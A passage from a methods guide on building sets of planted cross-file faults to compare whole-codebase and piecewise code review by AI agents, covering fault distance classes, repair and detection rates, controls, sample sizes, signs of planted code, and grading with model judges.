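Hunk divergence also can't describe a contract violation, since a fault made by one edit has only one hunk. For those faults, the experimenter has to measure the distance from the edit to the code that relies on it.

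### Five classes of distance, and Hunk4J

The same study sorts fixes into five classes by location alone, which makes the classes a better control than the divergence score. Nashid and colleagues applied both to Hunk4J, their collection of the 372 Java bugs in Defects4J (45 percent of 835) that developers fixed by editing more than one place.

| Class | Where the edits are | Bugs in Hunk4J | Average divergence |
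|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | In one method | 59 | 0.25 |
| Cluster | In one file, but not all in one method | 185 | 0.43 |
| Orbit | In several files of one package | 67 | 0.56 |
| Sprawl | In several packages; every pair shares more than three leading folders | 50 | 0.67 |
| Fragment | In several packages; some pair shares three folders or fewer | 11 | 0.74 |

Only the last three classes, with 128 bugs between them, involve more than one file. The boundary between Sprawl and Fragment is somewhat arbitrary. Nashid and colleagues set it at three because the median package in their data was six folders deep. Java projects tend to nest folders deeply. In a project whose paths are at most three folders long, every fault that crosses packages would count as Fragment. Anyone applying the classes to another project should base the threshold on that project's folder depth.

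Hunk4J also shows why distance is hard to study in natural bugs. Of the 244 bugs fixed in a single file, 49 (20 percent) needed four or more hunks. Of the 128 fixed in several files, 68 (53 percent) did. One fix changed exception handling in 26 places across 16 files. If reviewers did worse on the dispersed bugs, the cause could be the distance between the hunks or the number of them.

A hunk isn't necessarily a part of a joint fault. Nobody checked whether each edit in these bugs would be harmless without the others, and some may be one mistake repeated, like the 42-hour day. Hunk4J is a good guide to the distances in real fixes, but its bugs would need the full set of combination runs before anyone used them as joint faults.

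### Is a distant fault harder?

Most of the evidence comes from repair. Nashid and colleagues gave six language models the 372 bugs, along with the exact locations to change and the failing tests. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was most successful when it also received similar past fixes and could retry failed patches using the error messages. In that setup, it repaired 64 percent of the bugs confined to one method, but only 22 percent of those in Sprawl and 27 percent (three of 11) in Fragment.

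Newer systems show a much flatter pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) added 32 Python bugs to the collection and tested coding agents, which had to find the places to edit themselves but could run the tests as they worked. The table gives the share of bugs repaired by o4-mini and by the two best agents, Codex with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5.

| Class | o4-mini with feedback (372 bugs) | Codex (404 bugs) | Claude Code (404 bugs) |
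|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 64% | 92% | 100% |
| Cluster | 34% | 85% | 93% |
| Orbit | 28% | 90% | 88% |
| Sprawl | 22% | 92% | 92% |
| Fragment | 27% | 73% | 87% |

For Codex, Sprawl bugs were no harder than bugs in a single method. Its repair rate was lower for Fragment, but that class had 15 bugs, of which Codex repaired 11, and three more repairs would have closed the gap. The two weaker agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, did worst on the dispersed classes, but they struggled with the other classes too.

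Twelve bugs went unsolved by all four agents. Seven of them were in Cluster, where all the edits are in one file. This surprised Nashid and colleagues, but Cluster is by far the largest class. The unsolved bugs make up about 3.5 percent of Cluster, 4.2 percent of Orbit and 3.9 percent of Sprawl, and none are in Nucleus or Fragment. Eight of the twelve came from one project, JacksonDatabind, whose complicated type system probably caused more trouble than the distance between edits did.

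As with planted bugs, repair rates are only indirect evidence about review. The number of places that need a repair is also not entirely fixed. Claude Code repaired 93 percent of the bugs but changed every file that the developers had changed in only 66 percent. The difference is greater still with a joint fault, because undoing any one part removes the failure. One edit in one file repairs the email lockout, however far away the other part is, but a reviewer has to understand both parts.

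The best recent evidence on review itself comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), in which Yang, He and colleagues gave AI agents 1,000 proposed changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had since confirmed. The agents had access to the whole repository and didn't know whether there was a bug. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, reported 71.9 percent of the bugs in its first five comments on each change.

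A language model labelled each bug by whether a reader could see it in the changed lines. After adjusting for the size of the change and other factors, the odds of detection were 2.6 times higher for visible bugs. At that ratio, an agent that caught half of the bugs that weren't visible would catch about 72 percent of comparable visible ones. The difference is substantial, but it doesn't measure distance. Finding a bug that wasn't visible could require checking another file, knowing the project or running the code, and the study doesn't grade these bugs by how far away the missing information was.

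Judging by their logs, the agents seldom failed because they couldn't reach the right file. In an analysis of six leading models, 95.6 percent of runs opened the file that contained the defect, but only 56.2 percent correctly reported the bug. For a cross-boundary fault, it also matters whether the agent opened the other file, which Yang and colleagues didn't record. Given their result, it is plausible that when an agent can search the whole codebase, needing a second file matters more than how many folders away that file is. An experiment that varies only the distance could test this.

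### Moving the code and keeping the fault

To vary distance alone, the experimenter can plant the same fault in several layouts of the same program. The functions keep their text and only their files change. For the email lockout, the two layouts might differ only in where other files import the functions from:

```python
# Near layout: neighbouring files in one folder
from accounts.clean import normalise
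from accounts.lookup import find

# Far layout: different branches of the repository
from forms.input.clean import normalise
from storage.users.lookup import find
```

The folder distance is 0 in the first layout and 1 in the second. The call-graph distance is 2 in both, because `sign_in()` still calls the two functions. The work goes in this order:

1. Start from the sound code and move the functions, changing only the import lines and whatever else the move requires.
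2. Run the project's whole test suite on each sound layout.
3. Apply edits A' and B' to each layout and repeat the four runs of the oracle test.
4. Repeat the check that neither file gives the fault away.

The second step is necessary because moving a function can change what it does. `find()` searches a list called `users`. If that list used to be in the same file, the moved function has to import it:

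```python
# storage/users/lookup.py
from accounts.data import users
```

In Python, this line gives `lookup.py` its own name for the list that exists when the import runs. If a test later resets the site with `data.users = []`, other files that refer to `data.users` get the new, empty list, but `find()` keeps searching the old one. The test suite should catch this before anyone blames A' or B'. The experimenter can avoid the problem by importing the module `data` and writing `data.users` inside `find()`, and should then use the same wording in every layout.

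The fourth step matters because the code around a function can reveal its contract. If `find()` moves next to a function with the comment "addresses are always lower case here", a reader of that file has a clue that was missing from the near layout. The new location must also be plausible. `normalise()` could reasonably belong with the accounts or the forms, but a reviewer who found it among the payment code might examine it more closely just because it seemed out of place.

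Several other things have to stay the same in every layout:

- **The edits.** Each part should change the same lines in the same way, and the number of parts shouldn't vary.
- **The length of the files.** Moving `find()` from a file of 50 lines to one of 2,000 hides it among more code. Exchanging it for a function of similar length keeps both files about as long as before.
- **The amount of code under review.** In the study by Yang and colleagues, the odds of detection fell by about 40 percent for each standard deviation in the (logarithmic) number of changed lines. An agent that caught 60 percent of bugs in changes of average size would catch about 47 percent in changes one standard deviation larger.
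- **The order of the files.** A new path can move a file up or down an alphabetical list.

The last of these is probably minor. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) looked at files that developers changed again in the pull request (a proposed set of changes) immediately after the one under study. The share linked to bug fixes rose from 56.7 percent for files listed first to 61.5 percent for files in thirtieth place. The difference is small over such a long list, and something other than position may explain it. Showing the files in the same order in every layout keeps file order from affecting the comparison between layouts.

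In an online experiment with professional developers, Baum and colleagues used only one kind of fault, swapped arguments, because the chance of detection varies so much between kinds. They planted these faults in a small change, with 31 visible lines in two files, and in a large change that touched seven files. They varied the size of the change on purpose, to test its effect. A test of distance would keep the single kind of fault and hold the size constant as well.

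The same experiment suggests that changing the order in which reviewers see edits is another way to vary the distance between them. Baum and colleagues showed reviewers the same large changes in different orders, some of which kept related pieces of code together. For someone who reads from top to bottom, two edits are far apart if many others come between them. Reordering doesn't require moving any code within the program and can't break it. But it works only for reviewers who read in the order shown, and an agent that chooses which files to open may not.

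To vary call distance instead of folder distance, the experimenter can add functions that only pass a value along between the two parts of the fault, as Juliet's longer variants do. The short version then needs the same number of these functions somewhere outside the call path between the two parts, so that both versions contain the same amount of code.

One objection to relocation is that the resulting code isn't natural. Developers usually keep related functions together, and when they don't, the reason may itself make a fault more likely or harder to see. Relocation deliberately removes those reasons, so it estimates only the effect of distance. Measuring how reviewers perform on distant faults as they really occur also requires faults based on a project's own history. A set of fifty faults can include both kinds.

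### Distance is not separation

In piecewise review, the first consideration is whether one reviewer receives both parts of the fault. The distance between the two files does not determine this.

Suppose someone divides the website's 40 files at random into 8 pieces of 5. The piece containing file A also contains 4 of the other 39 files, so file B has a 4/39 chance (about 10 percent) of being in the same piece and a 35/39 chance (about 90 percent) of being in a different one. In general, with *N* files in pieces of *m*, the chance that two given files are separated is (*N* − *m*)/(*N* − 1).

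A joint fault with three parts in three files is harder to keep together, because a reviewer who sees only two of the parts can't rule out that the program is harmless. The chance that all three land in the same piece is 4/39 × 3/38, or less than 1 percent.

| Random division of 40 files | Two parts separated | No reviewer has all three parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pieces of 20 | 51% | 77% |
| 4 pieces of 10 | 77% | 95% |
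| 8 pieces of 5 | 90% | 99% |

Folder distance doesn't appear in this calculation because the files are divided at random. If the division instead follows dependencies, so that files that call each other tend to go to the same reviewer, `login.py` and `limits.py` will usually stay together. `normalise()` and `find()` probably will too, since the file with `sign_in()` depends on both. This kind of division separates fewer faults overall, but it may still separate `tags.py` from `family.py`, which don't call each other.

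When the code is divided by folder, two files go to the same reviewer exactly when they are in the same folder, so distance and separation can't be varied independently. If reviewers miss the distant faults, it is impossible to tell whether the cause was the distance between the parts or their separation across reviewers.

The distance between two parts of a fault should affect only reviewers who have both parts. If the parts are in different pieces and the reviewers don't communicate, the reviewer of file A has the same text whether file B is in the next folder or at the other end of the repository, apart from the path in an import line.

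A seeded set made only of widely dispersed faults could understate the harm of dividing the code if reviewers with the whole codebase already miss many of those faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers with the whole codebase explain 70 percent of near faults and 50 percent of distant ones. Suppose also that piecewise reviewers do equally well when they have both parts of a fault, and otherwise never explain it. Under the random division into 8 pieces, they explain about 7 percent of near faults and 5 percent of distant ones. Dividing the code then lowers the share explained by 63 points for near faults but only 45 for distant ones.

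The way to keep the two effects apart is to choose the pieces by listing files, not folders, and to include all four combinations:

| | Same reviewer | Different reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Near layout | Both files in one piece | Neighbouring files in two pieces |
| Far layout | Files from distant folders in one piece | Files from distant folders in two pieces |

Comparing the rows within the first column shows the effect of distance on someone who has both parts, and comparing the columns shows the effect of separation. A random division would put only about five of fifty faults in the first column, so the experimenter has to assign some pairs to the same piece deliberately ("Assembling a set of faults for a fair comparison of whole and piecewise review" covers how to compare the results).

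The record of each fault should include its distance in each layout and, for every division, whether any reviewer received all the code needed to see the harm. Whether a reviewer received that code has to be determined from the files each reviewer could open. If reviewers also get the code of every function their piece calls, the reviewer with `sign_in()` has both `normalise()` and `find()`, and the fault is no longer separated, even though files A and B are in different pieces.

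## Assembling a set of faults for a fair comparison of whole and piecewise review

Dividing a codebase among reviewers gives each one less to read, and together they may write more comments. A set made only of cross-boundary faults can't separate these effects from the loss of connections between files.

Splitting the code can have large side effects. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 repositories had fixed over 18 months, then asked coding agents to find them in the code as it stood beforehand. Agents found under 1 percent when they audited a whole repository at once, and roughly ten times as many when each session was given a small group of files. The sessions could still open the rest of the repository, so this was not strictly piecewise review. If splitting the code helps this much with faults in general, piecewise review could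 find more cross-boundary faults than whole review even while it hides many of them.

### What the set contains

A fair set has four ingredients, shown here with the 60-second session:

| Ingredient | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-boundary fault | `SESSION_LENGTH = 60`, and `login.py` expects seconds | Detection that depends on both files |
| Matched local fault | `SESSION_LENGTH = -3600` | The other effects of dividing the code |
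| Harmless twin | `SESSION_LENGTH = 60`, and `login.py` expects minutes | Objections to edits that do no harm |
| Untouched code | `SESSION_LENGTH = 3600`, and `login.py` expects seconds | Complaints that reviewers make anyway |

A negative session length is wrong in any unit, so a reader of `settings.py` can see the local fault without opening `login.py`. The local fault changes the same line as the cross-boundary fault and is about as long. The match isn't perfect, because the local fault logs people out immediately instead of after a minute, and severity can affect detection. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 found 45.8 percent of high-severity bugs but 27.0 percent of medium ones when it could revise its review.

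Joint and local faults should also match in number of edits, so a joint fault with two parts needs a local counterpart with two edits, such as removing two null checks from one function.

Many collections contain too little sound code. *Sphinx* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing pull requests, has 450 buggy cases and 50 clean ones for each programming language, so a reviewer who flags every case is right 90 percent of the time. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) has 25 pull requests with planted defects and 5 without. A set for comparing kinds of review should have at least as many harmless versions as faulty ones.

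The experimenter should finalise the set of faults before anyone chooses how to divide the code. Someone who already knew the division might favour faults that cross it, even unintentionally. For the same reason, whoever divides the code shouldn't know where the faults are. If the experiment needs some faults whose parts stay with one reviewer, a random draw can decide which faults those are.

### Local faults as the control

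Suppose reviewers find 60 percent of cross-boundary faults in whole review but 45 percent in piecewise review, while their detection of local faults falls from 70 to 68 percent. Reviewers of single files have everything they need to find the local faults, so the 2-point fall must come from something other than the boundary. If that other cause affects both kinds of fault equally, it explains 2 of the 15 points lost on cross-boundary faults, and the boundary explains the other 13.

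A file's position in a long list is one such cause. *Does Order Matter?* cites earlier findings that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change. A file that comes thirtieth in the whole codebase may come first in its piece, where any fault in it is easier to find. Local faults correct for this if their positions are similar to those of the cross-boundary faults.

Comparing drops in percentage points works best when whole review finds both kinds of fault about equally often. Suppose instead that switching to piecewise review lowers detection from 20 to 10 percent for cross-boundary faults and from 80 to 65 percent for local ones. The drop is larger for local faults in percentage points but larger for cross-boundary faults in proportion, since reviewers find only half as many of them. The experimenter can avoid most of this ambiguity by choosing local faults that are about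 as hard to find as the cross-boundary ones, and should decide on the measure before seeing the results.

### How many faults are enough

The most efficient design uses every seeded fault in both kinds of review, with different people or fresh model sessions for each. Here is one way to get the 60 and 45 percent above:

| | Found in piecewise review | Missed in piecewise review |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in whole review** | 35% | 25% |
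| **Missed in whole review** | 10% | 30% |

Only the 25 and 10 percent show a difference between the two kinds of review. Medical researchers have the same problem when they give two screening tests to the same patients, and the sample-size formula in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* works for faults too. Let *d* be the share of faults found in only one kind of review (0.35) and *e* the difference in detection (0.15). For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, the number of faults is

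*n* = (1.96 · √*d* + 0.84 · √(*d* − *e*²))² / *e*²,

which comes to about 120.

The number of faults needed depends heavily on *d*, which the experimenter won't know in advance. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* shows that, for detection rates *p* and *q*, *d* lies between their difference and *p* + *q* − 2*pq*. The upper limit applies when finding a fault in one kind of review doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. For rates of 60 and 45 percent, *d* ranges from 0.15 to 0.51, which requires between 50 and 176 faults. A small pilot can narrow this range.

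To analyse the results, let *b* be the number of faults found only in whole review and *c* the number found only in piecewise review. McNemar's test, as Düvel and Kopiez (2022) describe it in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, computes (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). With 120 faults, *b* is 30 and *c* is 12, so the result is 7.7, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Düvel and Kopiez recommend an exact version of the test, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version needs considerably more pairs for the same power. Anyone who plans to use that version should therefore plant more than 120 faults.

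Smaller sets can easily miss a difference of this size. A comparison using 50 faults would detect it only about 43 percent of the time, and one using 60 about half the time. *Pull Requests with Bugs* is a benchmark of 60 code-review questions from real GitHub code that require several steps of reasoning. Reasoning models outperformed Llama models without that ability by up to 25 percent on this benchmark. Finding cross-boundary faults takes a similar skill, but 60 questions are too few to measure a moderate effect of dividing the code.

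The control means that even more faults are needed, because the 13-point difference combines the uncertainty of two comparisons. Suppose reviewers find 12 percent of the local faults only in whole review and 10 percent only in piecewise review. With 120 faults of each kind, the 95 percent confidence interval for the boundary's effect runs from about 0 to 26 points. An 80 percent chance of detecting the effect requires about 250 faults of each kind. But local faults are much easier to make, and with 500 of them, about 190 cross-boundary faults would be enough.

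### Faults that share a repository

These calculations treat every fault as independent, but faults in one repository share its naming habits, its documentation and the reviewers' familiarity with it. The usual correction multiplies the number of faults needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of faults in each repository and *r* is the correlation between the results for two faults in the same repository. With ten faults per repository and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, so the experimenter needs 174 faults in 18 repositories instead of 120 in 12. Adding repositories helps more than adding faults to the same ones. In the verified part of CR-Bench-v2, one project, Django, supplies 63 of the 174 tasks.

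The analysis must also account for these groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions, because different wordings of one question aren't independent. For seeded faults, the equivalent is to resample whole repositories. The same paper cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for such evaluations, warns against treating repeated samples as independent. Three reviews of each of 40 faults therefore provide less information than one review of each of 120 faults.

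Faults in the same copy of the code can also interfere with each other. *CodeWalk* (2026) built repair tasks by combining real bugs in one repository, and admitted 74 percent of the single bugs it tried, 25 percent of the pairs and 11 percent of the triples. If each bug in a pair had passed independently at the single-bug rate, about 55 percent of pairs would have qualified, so combining bugs probably introduces additional problems. *Fixed or Deleted?* put multiple defects in separate files so that no single edit could repair two by accident.

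Finding one fault can affect whether a reviewer finds another, even in an unrelated file, because the reviewer may grow more suspicious or stop looking. This affects the two kinds of review differently. If a codebase has eight faults, a reviewer of the whole codebase has all eight to find, while each of eight piecewise reviewers has about one. Planting a single fault in each copy of the codebase avoids the problem but requires a complete review for every fault. Planting two or three per copy, in combinations that vary between copies, is a reasonable compromise.

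### Signs that give planted code away

Reviewers may find a seeded fault because it looks planted, without understanding what it does. The table lists common signs and ways to test for them.

| Sign | Test |
|---|---|
| Comments and names | Search for words such as "bug" or "unsafe", and compare how often planted and ordinary edits carry comments |
| Commit history | Try to recover the original lines from the reviewers' copy with version-control commands |
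| Uniform style | Mix planted edits with real ones and ask someone who hasn't seen the set to pick them out |
| Edit size | Compare the number of changed lines in faulty, local and harmless versions |

Commit history is the most damaging of these, since one command can list every planted line. Wei and colleagues deleted the whole history. Yang and colleagues, who used real bugs, kept the history up to the change under review and deleted everything after it. Keeping old commits makes the task more realistic because they can show why a contract exists. The experimenter then has to check that none of them contains the line that the fault replaced.

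Subtler signs need a statistical test, and Risse and colleagues provide a good model for one. They trained a simple classifier to label functions as vulnerable or secure from word counts alone, with no information about the order or structure of the code. The whole process took 30 minutes on a laptop. These are its F1 scores beside the best published ones:

| Dataset | Word counts only | Best published detector |
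|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The BigVul result is strong evidence against the dataset, because fewer than 5 percent of its functions are labelled vulnerable and calling everything vulnerable would score only about 0.09. The other two scores are less informative than they look. Calling everything vulnerable would score about 0.65 on Devign, where almost half the functions have that label, and about 0.10 on DiverseVul. Accuracy is better evidence on Devign, where word counts reached 63 percent and calling everything secure reached 52 percent.

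To apply this to a seeded set, the experimenter trains the classifier on the words that each edit adds and removes, using equal numbers of faulty and harmless edits. The parts of a joint fault have the same text in the harmless twin, so the harmless edits must come from elsewhere, and a convenient source is candidates from the same procedure that turned out to be harmless. All edits from one repository should go into either training or testing, because otherwise the classifier may just learn a project's vocabulary.

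With 240 edits, guessing would give 50 percent accuracy with a standard error of about 3 points. If the classifier gets much more than 56 percent right on the cross-boundary faults, the set is flawed, because a reviewer could use the same clues without connecting two files. The local faults are exempt, since a minus sign in `SESSION_LENGTH = -3600` is a legitimate clue. A low score doesn't prove that the set is clean, because word counts miss clues in layout and 240 examples are few to learn from. Asking a language model which edits look planted is a useful additional check.

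### What counts as finding a fault

The experimenter should write the scoring rule for each fault before the first review. *Fixed or Deleted?* used a scorer written before each pull request was opened, and checked that it detected the defect in the new code but not in the original. To score written comments, the experimenter can list the facts about both sides of the boundary that a correct explanation must contain. Trying the list on a few invented comments, some deserving credit and some not, will show whether it is clear.

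A matching rule that works for ordinary bugs can be too lenient for joint faults. Paina and colleagues count a finding as a match if fixing the cause of the reported bug would also fix the known one, and vice versa. On 307 findings with 67 expert-confirmed matches, their model judge had 98.8 percent precision and 97.6 percent recall. But undoing either part of a joint fault repairs it, so a judge using only this rule might credit a reviewer who objected to `normalise()` and knew nothing about `find()`.

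The comparison also needs a rule for counting false alarms, because a comment that matches no seeded fault may still be correct. In the study by Paina and colleagues, at most 8.1 percent of any agent's findings matched a known bug, but a panel of models confirmed 84 percent of the unmatched findings as real. The panel had to try to demonstrate each bug by running the code. A person who graded a sample without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it on 93 percent of the findings that both decided. Treating every unmatched comment as a false alarm would penalise the most thorough reviewers.

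A fairer method sorts review comments into three categories, as Kumar does in SWE-PRBench: confirmed (it matches a known issue), plausible (it is factually correct but doesn't match a known issue) and fabricated (it is wrong or refers to code that isn't there). Only fabricated comments count as false alarms. Kumar also allows each comment to match only one known issue, so that repeating a point earns no extra credit.

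### Checking a model judge

Before a language model grades all the comments, people have to check a sample of its decisions. The published checks vary in size and result:

| Study | Comments or reviews checked | Agreement with the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 40 | Kappa of 0.89 |
| Kumar | 30 | 83.3%, kappa of 0.75 |
| Pereira and colleagues, CR-Bench-v2 | 60 | 71.7% |

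Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. Thirty comments are too few for much confidence, since the true agreement behind 83.3 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 93 percent. The low figure for CR-Bench-v2 is partly due to the task, because the three human experts agreed with each other on only 48 to 75 percent of comments. Checking for a list of required facts should be easier than judging whether a comment is useful.

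The judge shouldn't be told whether a comment came from whole or piecewise review. If its error rates are then the same for both, they make the measured difference smaller but don't reverse it. Suppose the judge credits 90 percent of true detections and 5 percent of misses. Detection rates of 60 and 45 percent would appear as 56 and about 43 percent, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to just under 13. Mistakes that favour one side are more serious. Whole reviewers may write longer explanations that mention more files, and a judge might give credit for the length. The human check should therefore include comments from both kinds of review and compare the judge's error rates between them.

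### Bugs found and noise

A reviewer can usually find more bugs by writing more comments. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) turned known Python bugs into review tasks by giving agents the pull request that introduced each bug. A model judge classed every comment as a bug hit, a valid suggestion or noise. When GPT-5.2 looked again for bugs it had missed, the share of bugs it found rose from 27.0 to 32.8 percent, but the number of useful comments per noisy one fell from 5.11 to 1.95.

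The second version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2*, reversed half of that result, with a second look raising both the share of bugs found and the share of useful comments for all four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a judge for both versions. In the first, it rated 83.6 percent of GPT-5.2's comments useful before the second look and 66.1 percent after it. In the second, the figures were 81.7 and 89.5 percent. The new instructions told the judge to choose "noise" only for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful, which may explain part of the change. The results also depended on the judge. For one set of GPT-5-mini's reviews, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 41.7 percent of the comments useful, while GPT-5.4 rated 97.5 percent useful. The judges did agree on the direction of the change, so the safest comparison uses one judge with fixed instructions and reports detection and false alarms side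 by side.

Piecewise review complicates this trade-off because it uses more reviewers. If each reviewer may write five comments, a team of eight can write 40, while a single reviewer of the whole can write five. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's first comment caught 48.3 percent of the bugs that people had found before merging, its first five caught 79.6 percent, and its first ten caught 86.0 percent. Paina and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.94 between an agent's number of findings and the share of known bugs it found. Both kinds of review should therefore have the same total allowance of comments and, for models, a similar amount of computation.

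CR-Bench is a poor source of cross-boundary faults. Both versions leave out any bug whose faulty lines came from more than one pull request, which would exclude a joint fault whose parts arrived in separate changes. Its bugs could serve as local controls, but their fixes are public and models may have trained on them.

### When more context doesn't help

Whole review is a useful standard only if reviewers use the extra code. Kumar's results in SWE-PRBench suggest that they may not. Kumar compared three settings on a sample of 100 proposed changes. The first setting contained the change and a short summary, the second added information about the surrounding code, and the third also added outlines of the tests. Although the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, all eight models scored lower in the third setting than in the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.135 and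 then 0.122, where 1 is the maximum. Two Mistral models recovered slightly between the second setting and the third.

This score combines detection with other qualities and subtracts points for fabricated comments. Kumar gives detection rates only for the first setting, so some of the decline may come from extra fabricated comments rather than missed issues. Still, the added context didn't improve the reviews overall.

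A small gap between whole and piecewise review could therefore mean that dividing the code does little harm, or that reviewers with the whole codebase ignored the other files. A third group of reviewers, given only the two files involved in each fault, can help distinguish these explanations. If they explain 80 percent of the faults and reviewers with the whole codebase explain 45 percent, the faults are understandable, and the difficulty is finding the right files.

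### Recalibrating as models improve

A set of faults that suits one generation of models may be too easy for the next. Between February and July 2026, the highest share of bugs found in the study by Yang and colleagues rose from 47.7 to 71.9 percent. Once whole review finds nearly all the local faults, they are no longer a useful test of whether dividing the code helps. Before each experiment, a pilot should confirm that whole review finds perhaps 40 to 80 percent of local faults and of faults that span boundaries.

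If the share is too high or too low, the experimenter should redesign the faults, for example by using less familiar contracts or longer files, and change the local controls in the same way. Keeping only the faults that whole reviewers found in the pilot would bias the comparison, as would rewarding an injector for such faults.

The unpublished faults should stay unchanged so that results from different years remain comparable. If a new model does much better on them than on new faults made to the same design, the old ones may have leaked.

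Yang and colleagues found that asking reviewers for more comprehensive findings raised detection by about 6 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but had no effect for Claude Opus 5. Instructions tuned for piecewise review with an older model could therefore give one side an advantage that disappears with the next model, so the pilot should also retest the instructions for both kinds of review.
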